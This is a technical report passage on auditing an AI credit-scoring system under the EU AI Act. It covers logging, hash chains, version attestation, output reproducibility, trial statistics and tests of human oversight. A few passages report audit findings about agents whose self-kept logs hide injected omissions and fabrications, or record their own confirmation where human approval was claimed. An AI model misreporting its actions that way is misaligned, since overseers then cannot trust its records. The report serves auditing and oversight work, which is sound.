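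An engineer can test a system against the article's minimum list for remote biometric identification by running one session of ten face searches, three of which produce a match. The system fails if the log lacks the session times, the database searched, any of the three matching images or the identity of anyone who checked the matches. The list does not cover the seven images without a match, so an inspector can use the log to investigate a false match but perhaps not a missed one.

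Credit scoring has no such list, and the Commission's request for standards did not supply one. Mahale found that the request's logging specification is 32 words long and refers the standards bodies back to Article 12. Authorities can obtain the vendor's logs on a reasoned request, but the vendor largely decides what the logs contain.

Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the vendor to keep its logs for at least six months, the same minimum that applies to the bank. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years. An inspector who arrives in October may therefore find a full description of the system but no record of the March refusal.

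Under Article 86, an applicant refused credit has the right to a clear explanation from the bank, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. By Mahale's reading, this right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before Article 12 applies to credit scoring. Until then, a bank may have to give an explanation even though the AI Act does not yet require anyone to keep the records behind it.

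### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards go into more detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, defines traceability more precisely than the Act does. It requires logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A program can check part of this by comparing the version in each log entry with the vendor's list of assessed versions.

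The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. For example, a score below the cutoff should lead to a review by a loan officer. If the review never takes place, software that records only what officers do will record nothing. The vendor needs a program that finds scores below the cutoff that were never reviewed and logs each one.

Both drafts tie the choice of events to risk. Under the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that CEN circulated in November 2025, a provider must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log, and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation. If the credit vendor knows that its model is less accurate for self-employed applicants, it has a reason to log employment status and any warning the officer received. If it has overlooked that risk, it will probably not log the data that would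 reveal the problem, so the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

The international draft groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. In the credit system, an example of each could be an application listing a monthly income of €900,000, a gradual shift in the model's scores, and an officer's override. A log entry can contain a timestamp, the component that generated the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level.

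VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, describes the required log content mainly in terms of errors: error codes, their severity, and any retries or fallback steps. But an applicant can be wrongly refused without any software error, because the model may run as designed and still underestimate them. The vendor therefore has to log ordinary decisions too.

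VDE reports that governance rules must specify who can read, write or delete logs, and that outsiders may have access only if they can keep the logs secure and delete them when no longer needed. Under CEN's European draft, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Vendors and the people affected could disagree about which harms are irreversible. For example, a vendor could argue that a refused loan is reversible because the applicant can apply again, but the applicant may already have lost a house to another buyer.

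### A record of one refused loan

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding compliance gaps, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identity, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, the operator's identity and risk flags. Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list these fields for credit scoring. They are a sensible start, but they leave out most of what happens between the output and the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. It proposes also recording oversight checkpoints and who owned the final decision.

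The following record, with invented values, combines both approaches.

| Field | Entry | What an inspector can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Scored 9 March 2028, 10:14:07; refused 10:15:02 | The officer decided within 55 seconds |
| Input reference | Application 20817, saved copy 3, with its hash | Which data the model received |
| Model version | 4.2.1, with the hash of the model file | Whether the vendor had assessed this version |
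| Configuration | Approval cutoff 620; code release 88 | Which rule turned the score into a recommendation |
| Output | Score 584, "refuse" | Whether the recommendation follows from the cutoff |
| What the reviewer saw | Screen layout 12; score; factors: debts, income, postcode; no warnings | Whether the officer received the information the vendor promised |
| What the reviewer did | Officer 114; applicant's file not opened; no override | Who decided, and whether the officer looked beyond the score |

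The input reference must point to a saved copy. If it points to the customer's current entry in the bank's database and she reports a new salary in June, the inspector will see the June salary beside the March score.

The inspector can also find defects by comparing fields in the record, without questioning the officer. Suppose the saved application lists the applicant as self-employed and, according to the vendor's instructions, the system displays a warning in such cases. The record shows that no warning appeared, so the system has a defect. It also shows that the officer refused the loan without opening the file, which is fairly strong evidence that the officer relied on the score.

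The record cannot show whether the applicant's stated income was true. Even if the officer had opened the file, the record could not show whether the officer understood it. It also cannot show whether 584 was a fair estimate of her risk, because the bank never lent her the money. The three factors are the ones the screen displayed, but the model may have relied more on others. The inspector needs many records to find out whether similar applicants received loans.

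*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) distinguishes the recording duty in Article 12 from the human oversight duty in Article 14. A log may satisfy part of the recording duty but be useless as evidence of human oversight if it does not connect the output to the decision a person had to make. A log containing only "584, refuse, 10:14:07" would have this problem.

### What a hash chain can prove

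A log is weak evidence if the bank can edit it after a complaint without anyone noticing. Suppose an employee changes "file not opened" to "file opened" in October. A *hash chain* can reveal the change. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and changing even one letter gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, each hash covers the record and the hash before it:

hash of record n = SHA-256(hash of record n − 1, followed by record n)

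SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. If an employee edits record 500, its contents no longer match its stored hash. If the employee replaces that hash too, record 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An employee with full control of the log could rewrite it and recalculate every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents, notes that only an outside copy of a hash can reveal this. The bank could send its latest hash to an independent timestamping service every night. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without a safeguard like this, outsiders still have to trust the log's operator.

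A chain can pass verification even if its records are false or incomplete. It will pass if the software logs a warning that never appeared on the officer's screen. It will also pass if the software never recorded an event, or if the newest records disappear, because every remaining link is intact.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured how often records go missing when equipment fails. The tested system decides whether an AI agent, a program that acts by calling other software, may make a particular call. It writes each decision to a hash chain before it answers, and gives no decision if it cannot write the record. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, and compared 155,946 requests with the chain. Every decision that reached the requesting program had exactly one record. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed records before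 they were safely on disk. Over five runs with crashes, seven decisions lost their records, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw could detect the loss only because the requesting program kept its own list.

Deliberate omissions are just as hard to detect from the log alone. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, reports an experiment in which other researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. Zhao also proves that if someone can leave out a violation without changing any independent record, an auditor cannot conclude that no violation happened, because the evidence looks the same either way.

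The bank already has an independent record of its refusals if a separate system sends the refusal letters. An acceptance criterion could require each letter to match exactly one refusal in the scoring log, and vice versa. If the letter system sent 412 refusal letters in March and the log contains 409 refusals, at least three are missing from the log. This check would not catch a refusal that an officer gave by telephone without a letter or a log entry.

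### Identifying the version

The record of the refused loan includes a hash of the model file because someone could replace the file and keep the version number "4.2.1". With the hash, an engineer can check whether the file on the bank's server is the one the vendor assessed.

The same model can lead to different decisions if the vendor changes the cutoff or the code that calculates an applicant's debts. If a language model reads bank statements, a new prompt can change the result too. The vendor therefore needs identifiers for the training data, model, prompt, code and settings. It can list them in one file for each release and put that file's hash in every log record.

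appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends tools that give each data set a unique identifier and each training run its own number, so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was built. Buscemi and colleagues include version control and data lineage in their catalogue of checks, but classify both as controls rather than tests. The vendor could add a test in which an auditor picks 20 log records at random, and the vendor passes only if it retrieves every listed component within one working day and all the hashes match.

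A *bill of materials* lists the components of a piece of software, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds models and data sets, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for them. If a library turns out to miscalculate dates, the vendor can search its bills of materials for the affected releases, then search the logs for the applicants those releases scored.

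The vendor writes the list, so an inspector may want evidence that the model really came from those parts. An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named artefact was produced or tested in a stated way. in-toto provides a standard format for attestations, which identifies each artefact by its hash. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, uses attestations to describe which service built a piece of software and from what source. Its build track has three main levels. Level 1 requires the description to exist, Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 requires that service to be strongly protected against tampering.

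Developers created both for ordinary software, but a vendor can treat a training run as a build. The training service would sign a statement listing the model's hash and the data set and code used to produce it. The inspector would verify the signature and compare the hash with the one in the March record. The attestation would show which data set the vendor used, but not whether it contained enough self-employed applicants. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that the AI Act suggests a need to attest model versions but does not define how.

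A vendor that rents another company's language model usually cannot hash the model file. Kadaboina (2026) warns in *Pramāṇa* that companies hosting such models may update them without notice. The vendor can log the model's name, the time and the full response, and ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes. It could also send the model the same 50 invented bank statements every morning and investigate any jump in the error rate. This would probably reveal a large change but could miss a small one.

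### Privacy and cost

A bank's log of refused loans contains incomes, debts and addresses. Keeping all of it for years would help an inspector, but European data protection law allows the bank to keep personal data only as long as necessary. CEN's international draft requires the provider to explain and justify the limits that privacy and storage place on its logs, but leaves the provider to choose those limits.

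The vendor could keep only a hash of each application. If the applicant later produces a copy, the hash shows whether it is the version the model received, but the data cannot be recovered from the hash if nobody has a copy. Hashing also gives little protection to a short entry such as an income, because someone could hash every plausible income until one matches. Adding a secret random value to the income before hashing it prevents this.

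Another option is to encrypt the personal content and store it separately from the chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the system erases the encrypted content after the retention period but keeps its hash and the decision, so the chain can still be verified. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that encrypts content by default and can disclose single events, so a bank could show an inspector one application without revealing the others. The recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but it explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event is recorded.

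Erasing data always removes some evidence. Once the bank has erased the March application, the log still shows that model 4.2.1 gave a score of 584, but nobody can check whether the model received the right income figure. The bank could keep full applications until the deadline for complaints and lawsuits has passed, then keep only the versions, scores and officers' actions.

A credit-scoring system's records need little storage if the vendor chooses the fields carefully. At 2 kilobytes per record, 500,000 applications a year take up 1 gigabyte. Adding a 300-kilobyte screenshot of what the officer saw for each application would take up another 150 gigabytes and store more personal data. The record above therefore stores the layout number and the displayed values, which an engineer can use to rebuild the screen.

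Writing each record safely before answering also takes time. In Shaw's system, this step took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer organisation could still make a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays. That is about five million a day, and few banks receive anywhere near that many loan applications. Shaw measured this rate on a single laptop, so results on other machines will differ.

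The larger problem is that a failed log can stop the service. A bank can usually make a loan applicant wait an hour while engineers repair the database, but a hospital may not be able to delay an urgent decision that long. Shaw's system lets an organisation choose, for each of an agent's roles, whether to refuse the call or let it run with a marker that shows the gap in the log. The provider should make this choice before the first outage. The international draft standard requires the provider to document how the system handles logging failures.

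### An agent that calls several tools

Suppose the vendor replaces its scoring software with an agent that reads bank statements, queries a credit bureau, runs the scoring model and drafts a decision for the officer. A single record of the refusal could fail to show the cause, because the scoring model may have worked correctly on a salary that the agent misread.

Mahale sets out 12 requirements for recording such a process. At the most basic level, every step needs the identifier of the whole run, its position in the run, its type, its input and output, and the identifier of the step whose output it used. For one refused loan, the main fields might look like this:

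| Step | Tool | Output | Uses output from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank statement reader | Salary: €250 a month | – |
| 2 | Credit bureau query | Debts: €9,000 | – |
| 3 | Scoring model 4.2.1 | Score: 431 | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Decision draft | "Refuse" | Step 3 |

The inspector starts with the refusal and follows the last column back to the salary. If the bank statement shows €2,500, the agent dropped a zero in step 1. The inspector could not have found this error from a log that held only the score and the refusal.

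Kadaboina proposes a format that could catch some of these errors automatically. Each factual claim by an agent includes a reference to its source and the source's hash, and a program checks the claim and marks it as verified, rejected or unverifiable. If the bank also has the salary in a payroll record, the program can compare the numbers and reject the figure of €250. The program does not judge whether the applicant is creditworthy, and it would accept a false salary if the payroll record contained it too.

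Some information that is easy to record at the time cannot be recovered later. The bureau's data may change the next day, so the agent must save the answer it received and the time it arrived. Language models also make random choices as they write, and engineers who want to rerun a decision may need the numbers used to make those choices. Mahale estimates that recording the source of this randomness takes no extra resources if the vendor plans for it from the start. Saving the probabilities of all the words the model could have chosen is the requirement that would take the most resources. Mahale derived the list of requirements from theory, and no provider has tried to follow it.

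The bureau and the language model's owner keep their own logs, so the bank may never hold a complete record. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same difficulty where several agents share a decision. The Act requires each company to keep only the logs under its control. Mahale proposes that all the companies use a common identifier for each run, and that the documentation list who holds each part of the record.

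The record must also show separately whether an action was permitted and whether it was completed. In Shaw's tests, the system recorded decisions for 287 requests that received no answer. An auditor who counted recorded permissions as completed actions would have been wrong about some of these requests.

Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor narrows this to emails with attachments in March and compares the agent's log, the permissions on a separate server and the deliveries at the mail gateway. For one email, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission, which contradicts the claim. For another, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor cannot decide whether a person approved it. The gateway also shows four emails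 where the agent's log has three, even though the log's hash chain is intact. People and the agent may have used the same account, so the auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth.

A bank whose agent sends refusal letters could use the same method. Each letter at the mail gateway would need an earlier approval by a loan officer, recorded on a separate server. The approval would have to name the applicant and contain the letter's hash. The bank should decide before the test how to count cases that the records cannot settle. If these do not count as failures, a bank that loses its approval log will score better than one whose log shows a violation.

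## Making a test result repeatable

A log lets an inspector reconstruct one decision. To check a general claim, such as the accuracy figure in the instructions for use, the inspector has to repeat the vendor's test and compare the results. The inspector might want the same output bit for bit, the same measured rate within a stated margin, or the same conclusion from a new test by someone else. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) proposes three degrees of reproducibility that roughly match these: the rerun reproduces the outcome, only the analysis, or only the conclusion.

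### Which duty needs which

Reproducing an output exactly is most useful for traceability. The record of the March refusal lists model 4.2.1 and a score of 584, so an engineer who loads that version and the saved application should get 584 again. A conventional scoring model, which applies a fixed formula to a few dozen inputs, normally passes this check. If the rerun gives 571, the record probably has the wrong version, settings or input.

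Exact repetition also makes it easier to test explanations, such as the claim that an income of €34,000 would have been enough for approval. If the model sometimes gives different decisions on the same application, one approval at €34,000 doesn't show that the change in income caused it. The engineer would have to score the application many times with each income and compare the approval rates.

The AI Act does not require identical output when a test is repeated. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) notes that regulations in general do not require it, though they often require that others can check a recorded result. For Article 12, a saved output is enough to show what the system did.

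When the accuracy figure under Article 13 is tested again, the result needs to be the same rate within a margin, because the figure describes many decisions. The same applies to testing the Act's requirement that a high-risk system perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

To repeat the test of human oversight under Article 14, or the check of whether loan officers understand the guide, a supervisor needs new officers and new outputs. Officers who have already seen the 12 test outputs may remember the answers. The supervisor should expect the counts to differ but the conclusion to stay the same.

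### Why a language model can change its answer

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. Setting the *temperature* to zero removes this randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. The same input should then always give the same answer.

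Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

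The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

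An answer can depend on how busy the server is, because other customers' requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Servers process several requests together in a *batch* to save time, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When the server has only one request, two parts of the chip each add a pair, and the chip then combines the two sums. When it has four requests, each part handles whole requests and adds each request's four numbers in turn.

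Different hardware can also change the answer. Suzuki built a system in which a language model judges whether documents about a medical device meet a stated requirement, and ran it on two types of graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most language models. With the same software and settings, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. Two machines with the same type of GPU gave identical results, so the difference came from the type of chip.

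Unannounced updates by suppliers also make test results harder to repeat. The model developer Cohere warns customers that such updates may invalidate a *seed*, the number that makes random choices repeatable.

Suzuki measured how much this matters to a customer. In October 2026 he sent 70 requests about blood glucose meters to 14 commercial deployments, each a combination of a model and the service through which a customer reaches it. He sent every deployment each request five times on each of two days. All 14 gave different answers to at least one request, and 12 changed at least one verdict. On one request, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

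The cited passages changed more often than the verdict. Through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 5.5 cited different passages on 23 of the 70 requests and changed its verdict on 11. An auditor who ran such a model twice on the credit vendor's documentation could get different verdicts, or the same verdict based on different passages.

Suzuki could not turn off randomness in most of these deployments. Eight rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but ignored it. The remaining two both ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero. The model's full output varied on 31 requests and its verdict on four when accessed through Anthropic's interface, compared with two and none through Amazon's service. A test report that names only the model therefore omits the service used to access it, which can affect the result.

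### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove most of this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. Suzuki did the same with Gemma 4 31B, which he ran on his own server, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. When he switched the method off and had eight senders make requests at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict varied on five.

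Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, attributed inconsistent answers to model size. They tested models on financial tasks at temperature zero and found that two small ones always repeated their answers, while one with 120 billion parameters did so only 12.5% of the time. They advised banks to prefer small models for regulated work. But they ran each condition only 16 times, and the model that Thinking Machines Lab made fully repeatable was almost twice as large as their 120-billion-parameter model. How a company runs a model seems to matter more than the model's size.

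Estimates of how much repeatability slows a system down vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds for work that standard software did in 26, and an improved version took 42. Suzuki's test took 18% longer. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual method cut the amount of work a server could do by up to 74%. Their own method, which fills every batch up to a fixed size, handled 15% to 324% more than the usual one but is inefficient when the server has few requests. *EigenAI* (2026) reports the lowest figure, a delay of about 1.8% for its own system.

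A server that also handles ordinary requests can lose more speed. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing exact repetition could slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggests this may be why companies mostly use the technique for debugging and verification.

A vendor could save money by using exact repetition only for its tests, but it would then be testing a different configuration from the one the bank uses. Setting the temperature to zero only for tests causes the same problem. Suppose a smudged digit is a 7, and the model reads it as 7 with a probability of 60% and as 1 with a probability of 40%. At temperature zero the model always reads it as 7, so the test would miss the error that occurs in 40% of cases with the bank's normal settings.

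### How many trials a claim needs

If outputs vary, the vendor can still show that the system succeeds often enough. Suppose the scoring system uses a language model to read salaries from bank statements, and the vendor claims that it reads at least 95% of them correctly. A system with a success rate of p passes all n independent trials with probability pⁿ. If pⁿ is at most 0.05, a system with a success rate below p has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. If the system passes every trial, the vendor can therefore claim a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence.

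For a 90% success rate, 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, so 29 trials without a failure are enough. For a 95% rate, the vendor needs 59. If the vendor allows one failure, it can calculate the number of trials in the same way.

| Success rate to show | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A perfect result in a small test is weak evidence that the result is repeatable. Suzuki notes that after five identical runs of one request, the chance that any given run differs could still be as high as 45%.

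The vendor must set the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts. A system that is right 89% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing the 29-trial test for 90% accuracy. If the vendor runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 29%. Even a system that reads 97% of salaries correctly has only a 17% chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake, so its vendor would do better with a larger test that allows some failures.

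When a test has some failures, the vendor should report an interval. The Wilson interval works well for this. With s successes and f failures in n trials, its 95% limits are:

(s + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(s × f ÷ n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

If the system reads 190 of 200 salaries correctly, its measured accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.0% to 97.3%. This result supports a claim that accuracy is at least 90%, but not that it is at least 95%.

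The more familiar interval, based on the normal distribution, fails for small tests. If 20 of 20 trials succeed, it runs from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 items. With few items, only the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval did well, as did the Jeffreys interval.

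### Trials from the wrong population

These formulas assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the population the claim is about. Running the system on one statement 59 times doesn't count as 59 trials of how well it reads statements, and if the output is identical each time, the other 58 runs add no information.

Suppose the vendor tests only statements from salaried employees, and the system reads all 59 correctly. At the bank, 15% of applicants are self-employed, and the system reads only 60% of their statements correctly. Even if it reads every employee's statement correctly, its overall accuracy is 94%, below the 95% that the test seemed to show. Testing more employees' statements would not reveal the problem. The vendor should draw statements at random from the bank's real applications and, if it makes a claim about self-employed applicants, test enough of their statements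 separately.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate for the population has a wider interval, because another sample of questions might have been harder. The accuracy figure in the instructions for use is normally a claim about the population, but an inspector who reruns the vendor's own 200 statements checks only the accuracy on those statements.

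If the rerun that gave 74% instead of 81% used the same loans and the same repeatable model, chance cannot explain the gap. If the vendor and the inspector each drew their own 200 loans, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight percentage points. With 2,000 loans each, a gap of more than three points would need another explanation.

An inspector should also not treat "no significant difference" as proof that two rates are the same, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference. An equivalence test avoids this mistake by requiring the whole interval for the difference to fit within a margin fixed beforehand. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, used such a test to compare models at temperature zero with the same models at their default settings. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and both sides measure exactly 95%. With 200 statements each,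 the interval is too wide to show equivalence, but 1,000 each are enough.

### What a test package contains

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the following package. The examples are for the software that reads salaries.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Test data, or a way to draw them | 1,000 statements with the correct salary for each, or the rule and seed for selecting them from last year's applications |
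| Model identifier | Supplier and service; model name requested and name returned; file hash if the vendor has the file |
| Settings | Prompt, temperature and output limit; on the vendor's own server, also the GPU type and software versions |
| Scoring code | A program that compares each salary with the correct one and counts an unreadable answer as wrong |
| Pass condition, with a date | At least 950 of 1,000 correct, and at least 90% correct for self-employed applicants |
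| Expected spread | Five runs gave between 957 and 963 correct answers |
| Full log | Every input, answer and score |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording most of these. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU, wrote this guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance warns against adjusting prompts on the same data that produce the final result, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If the vendor keeps testing on the same 1,000 statements and rewrites its prompt 30 times until the software passes, the prompt may suit those statements better than others. The package should therefore identify which data the vendor used for adjustments and which it kept for the final test.

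Before the test, the vendor can send a hash of the pass condition to an independent timestamping service, as the bank could do with its logs, because a date alone does not prove that the vendor fixed the condition in advance.

Inspectors need to know how much a test's results normally vary to judge whether a different result is a warning sign. *MemCode* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, answered the same 1,540 questions in six runs at temperature zero. Its accuracy varied by only 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions, even though the model's answers were not fully repeatable. If an inspector reran such a test and accuracy was five percentage points lower, normal variation would probably not explain the difference.

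Few published results come with such a package. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. These were mostly public comparisons of models rather than evidence for a regulator, but a vendor that reports its tests the same way will produce results that nobody can check.

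For a fresh test, an inspector needs data that the vendor has never seen. NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests models on such data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A financial supervisor could keep 200 statements secret and run them through the vendor's scoring code. If the software reads 96% of the vendor's statements correctly but only 85% of the secret ones, the vendor may have fitted the software to its own data, or the secret set may be harder. The supervisor can compare the two sets to find out which.

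### When a full rerun is impossible

The vendor must keep its documentation for ten years, but suppliers often retire a hosted model with only a few months' notice. If the vendor runs a model itself, it can archive the model file and software, though Suzuki warns that the right GPU may no longer be available. If only the supplier holds the model, the vendor is left with just the saved outputs once the model is retired. An inspector can rerun the scoring code on these outputs to find counting errors, but cannot check that the model produced them.

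When a vendor has to replace a model or a GPU, it can run the old and new configurations on the same test data and list every answer that changed. It has to do this while the old configuration is still available.

A supplier's interface can also mislead the vendor about which settings were applied. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, while the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers. A vendor using OpenRouter could therefore record "temperature zero" in good faith even though the setting had no effect. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) keeps a more careful record, listing the model name requested from each supplier, the name returned and the address of the service, and marking undisclosed settings as unknown.

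*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method the vendor can use to detect silent updates. The vendor repeatedly requests a single token from the model and compares the average token probabilities over time. The method detected changes as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It would probably catch smaller changes than the daily test with 50 invented bank statements, but it works only if the supplier reveals the probabilities. If it detects a change, the vendor would still have to rerun the full test to find out whether the software got worse.

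Real bank statements raise the same privacy problem as the logs. The inspector can bring the scoring code to the bank and take away only the counts. Once the bank has erased the statements, nobody can repeat the original test, but an inspector can use the selection rule to draw new statements and compare the rates. Invented statements avoid the privacy problem and can stay in the package permanently. They are useful for checking whether an update broke something, but they may be tidier than real ones, so a high score on them is weak evidence of accuracy at the bank.

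Some tests use a language model as the grader, for example to judge whether explanations to refused applicants are correct. Its answers can vary, so the package also needs the grader's identifier, settings and logs. The International Network recommends checking the grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and considering whether a fixed rule could replace it. A fixed rule is enough for checking salaries, because a program only has to compare two numbers.

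A consistent grader can still be wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations are correct, and the grader accepts 99% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 931, so the vendor reports 93% instead of 90% and would pass a 92% threshold. An inspector who reran the package with the same grader would get about 93% again. To find the error, people would have to check some of the explanations, including enough wrong ones to see how many the grader accepts.

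## Testing whether human oversight works

An engineer can test human oversight much as they would test software, by giving loan officers outputs already known to be right or wrong and counting how they respond. Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five things overseers must be able to do, and a tester can observe something about each.

### The five abilities as observations

The abilities in this table follow the text published by the European Commission. The tests and pass conditions are illustrative.

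| Ability | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong | Adds 40 points to every score in a training copy of the system from noon on Tuesday | An officer reports the jump by noon on Wednesday |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Gives two similar groups of officers the same faulty applications, one group with the score and one without | The group with the score catches at most 10 fewer errors per 100 |
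| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Repeats the 12-output test of the instructions for use | Officers reach the same pass marks as in that test |
| (d) Decide not to use, disregard, override or reverse an output | Asks officers to do each of these on a test file | The letter and every bank record show the officer's decision |
| (e) Stop the system safely | Asks an officer to press the stop button halfway through a batch of 500 applications | No letter goes out afterwards, and every unfinished file moves to a manual queue |

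The test for automation bias needs a comparison group of officers who don't see the score, because officers also make mistakes without it. If officers catch 88 of 100 misread salaries without the score and 70 with it, the score probably accounts for 18 of the 30 misses. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a similar comparison in medicine, a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias.

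Reversing an output can be harder than overriding it, because an officer overrides a score before a refusal goes out. To reverse a refusal that has already gone out, the officer may have to correct the letter, the customer's file and any other database that has received the result. A tester should therefore check all of these, as well as the officer's screen.

Officers also need to be free to use the override button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm an officer's career where the employer measures how many cases staff complete. If officers earn a bonus for 60 files a day and each override takes 20 minutes of paperwork, they may not use the button even if it passes every technical test.

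### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test these abilities. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that officers have had adequate training and that a stop button exists. This takes little time, but useless oversight can pass because the checklist doesn't test what officers do with a wrong score. The second is an experiment in which officers oversee the system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs they detect and correct. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score, to see which helps officers most.

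Official bodies have mostly published checklists and guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, issued a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers roles and responsibilities, scenario-based training, awareness of automation bias and reviews after failures. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the harmonised standards are ready. The questions Punzi and colleagues wrote with an Italian bank are also a checklist, intended partly to make developers think.

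*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), tells organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to log every override with the reasons for it. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which a tester gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. This is close to a seeded-error test, but the toolkit lists it only as an option to consider.

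Experiments cost more because they require people who can design and interpret studies of human behaviour. Their results may also not apply elsewhere. The share of errors that loan officers catch is a poor guide to how many radiologists would catch, and it may be out of date once the bank updates its model or hires new staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But useless oversight can still tick every box, and that clear result would not trigger an experiment. It would be safer to decide whether to run one based on the harm a missed error could cause, so that a bank tests its mortgage officers even if their paperwork is flawless.

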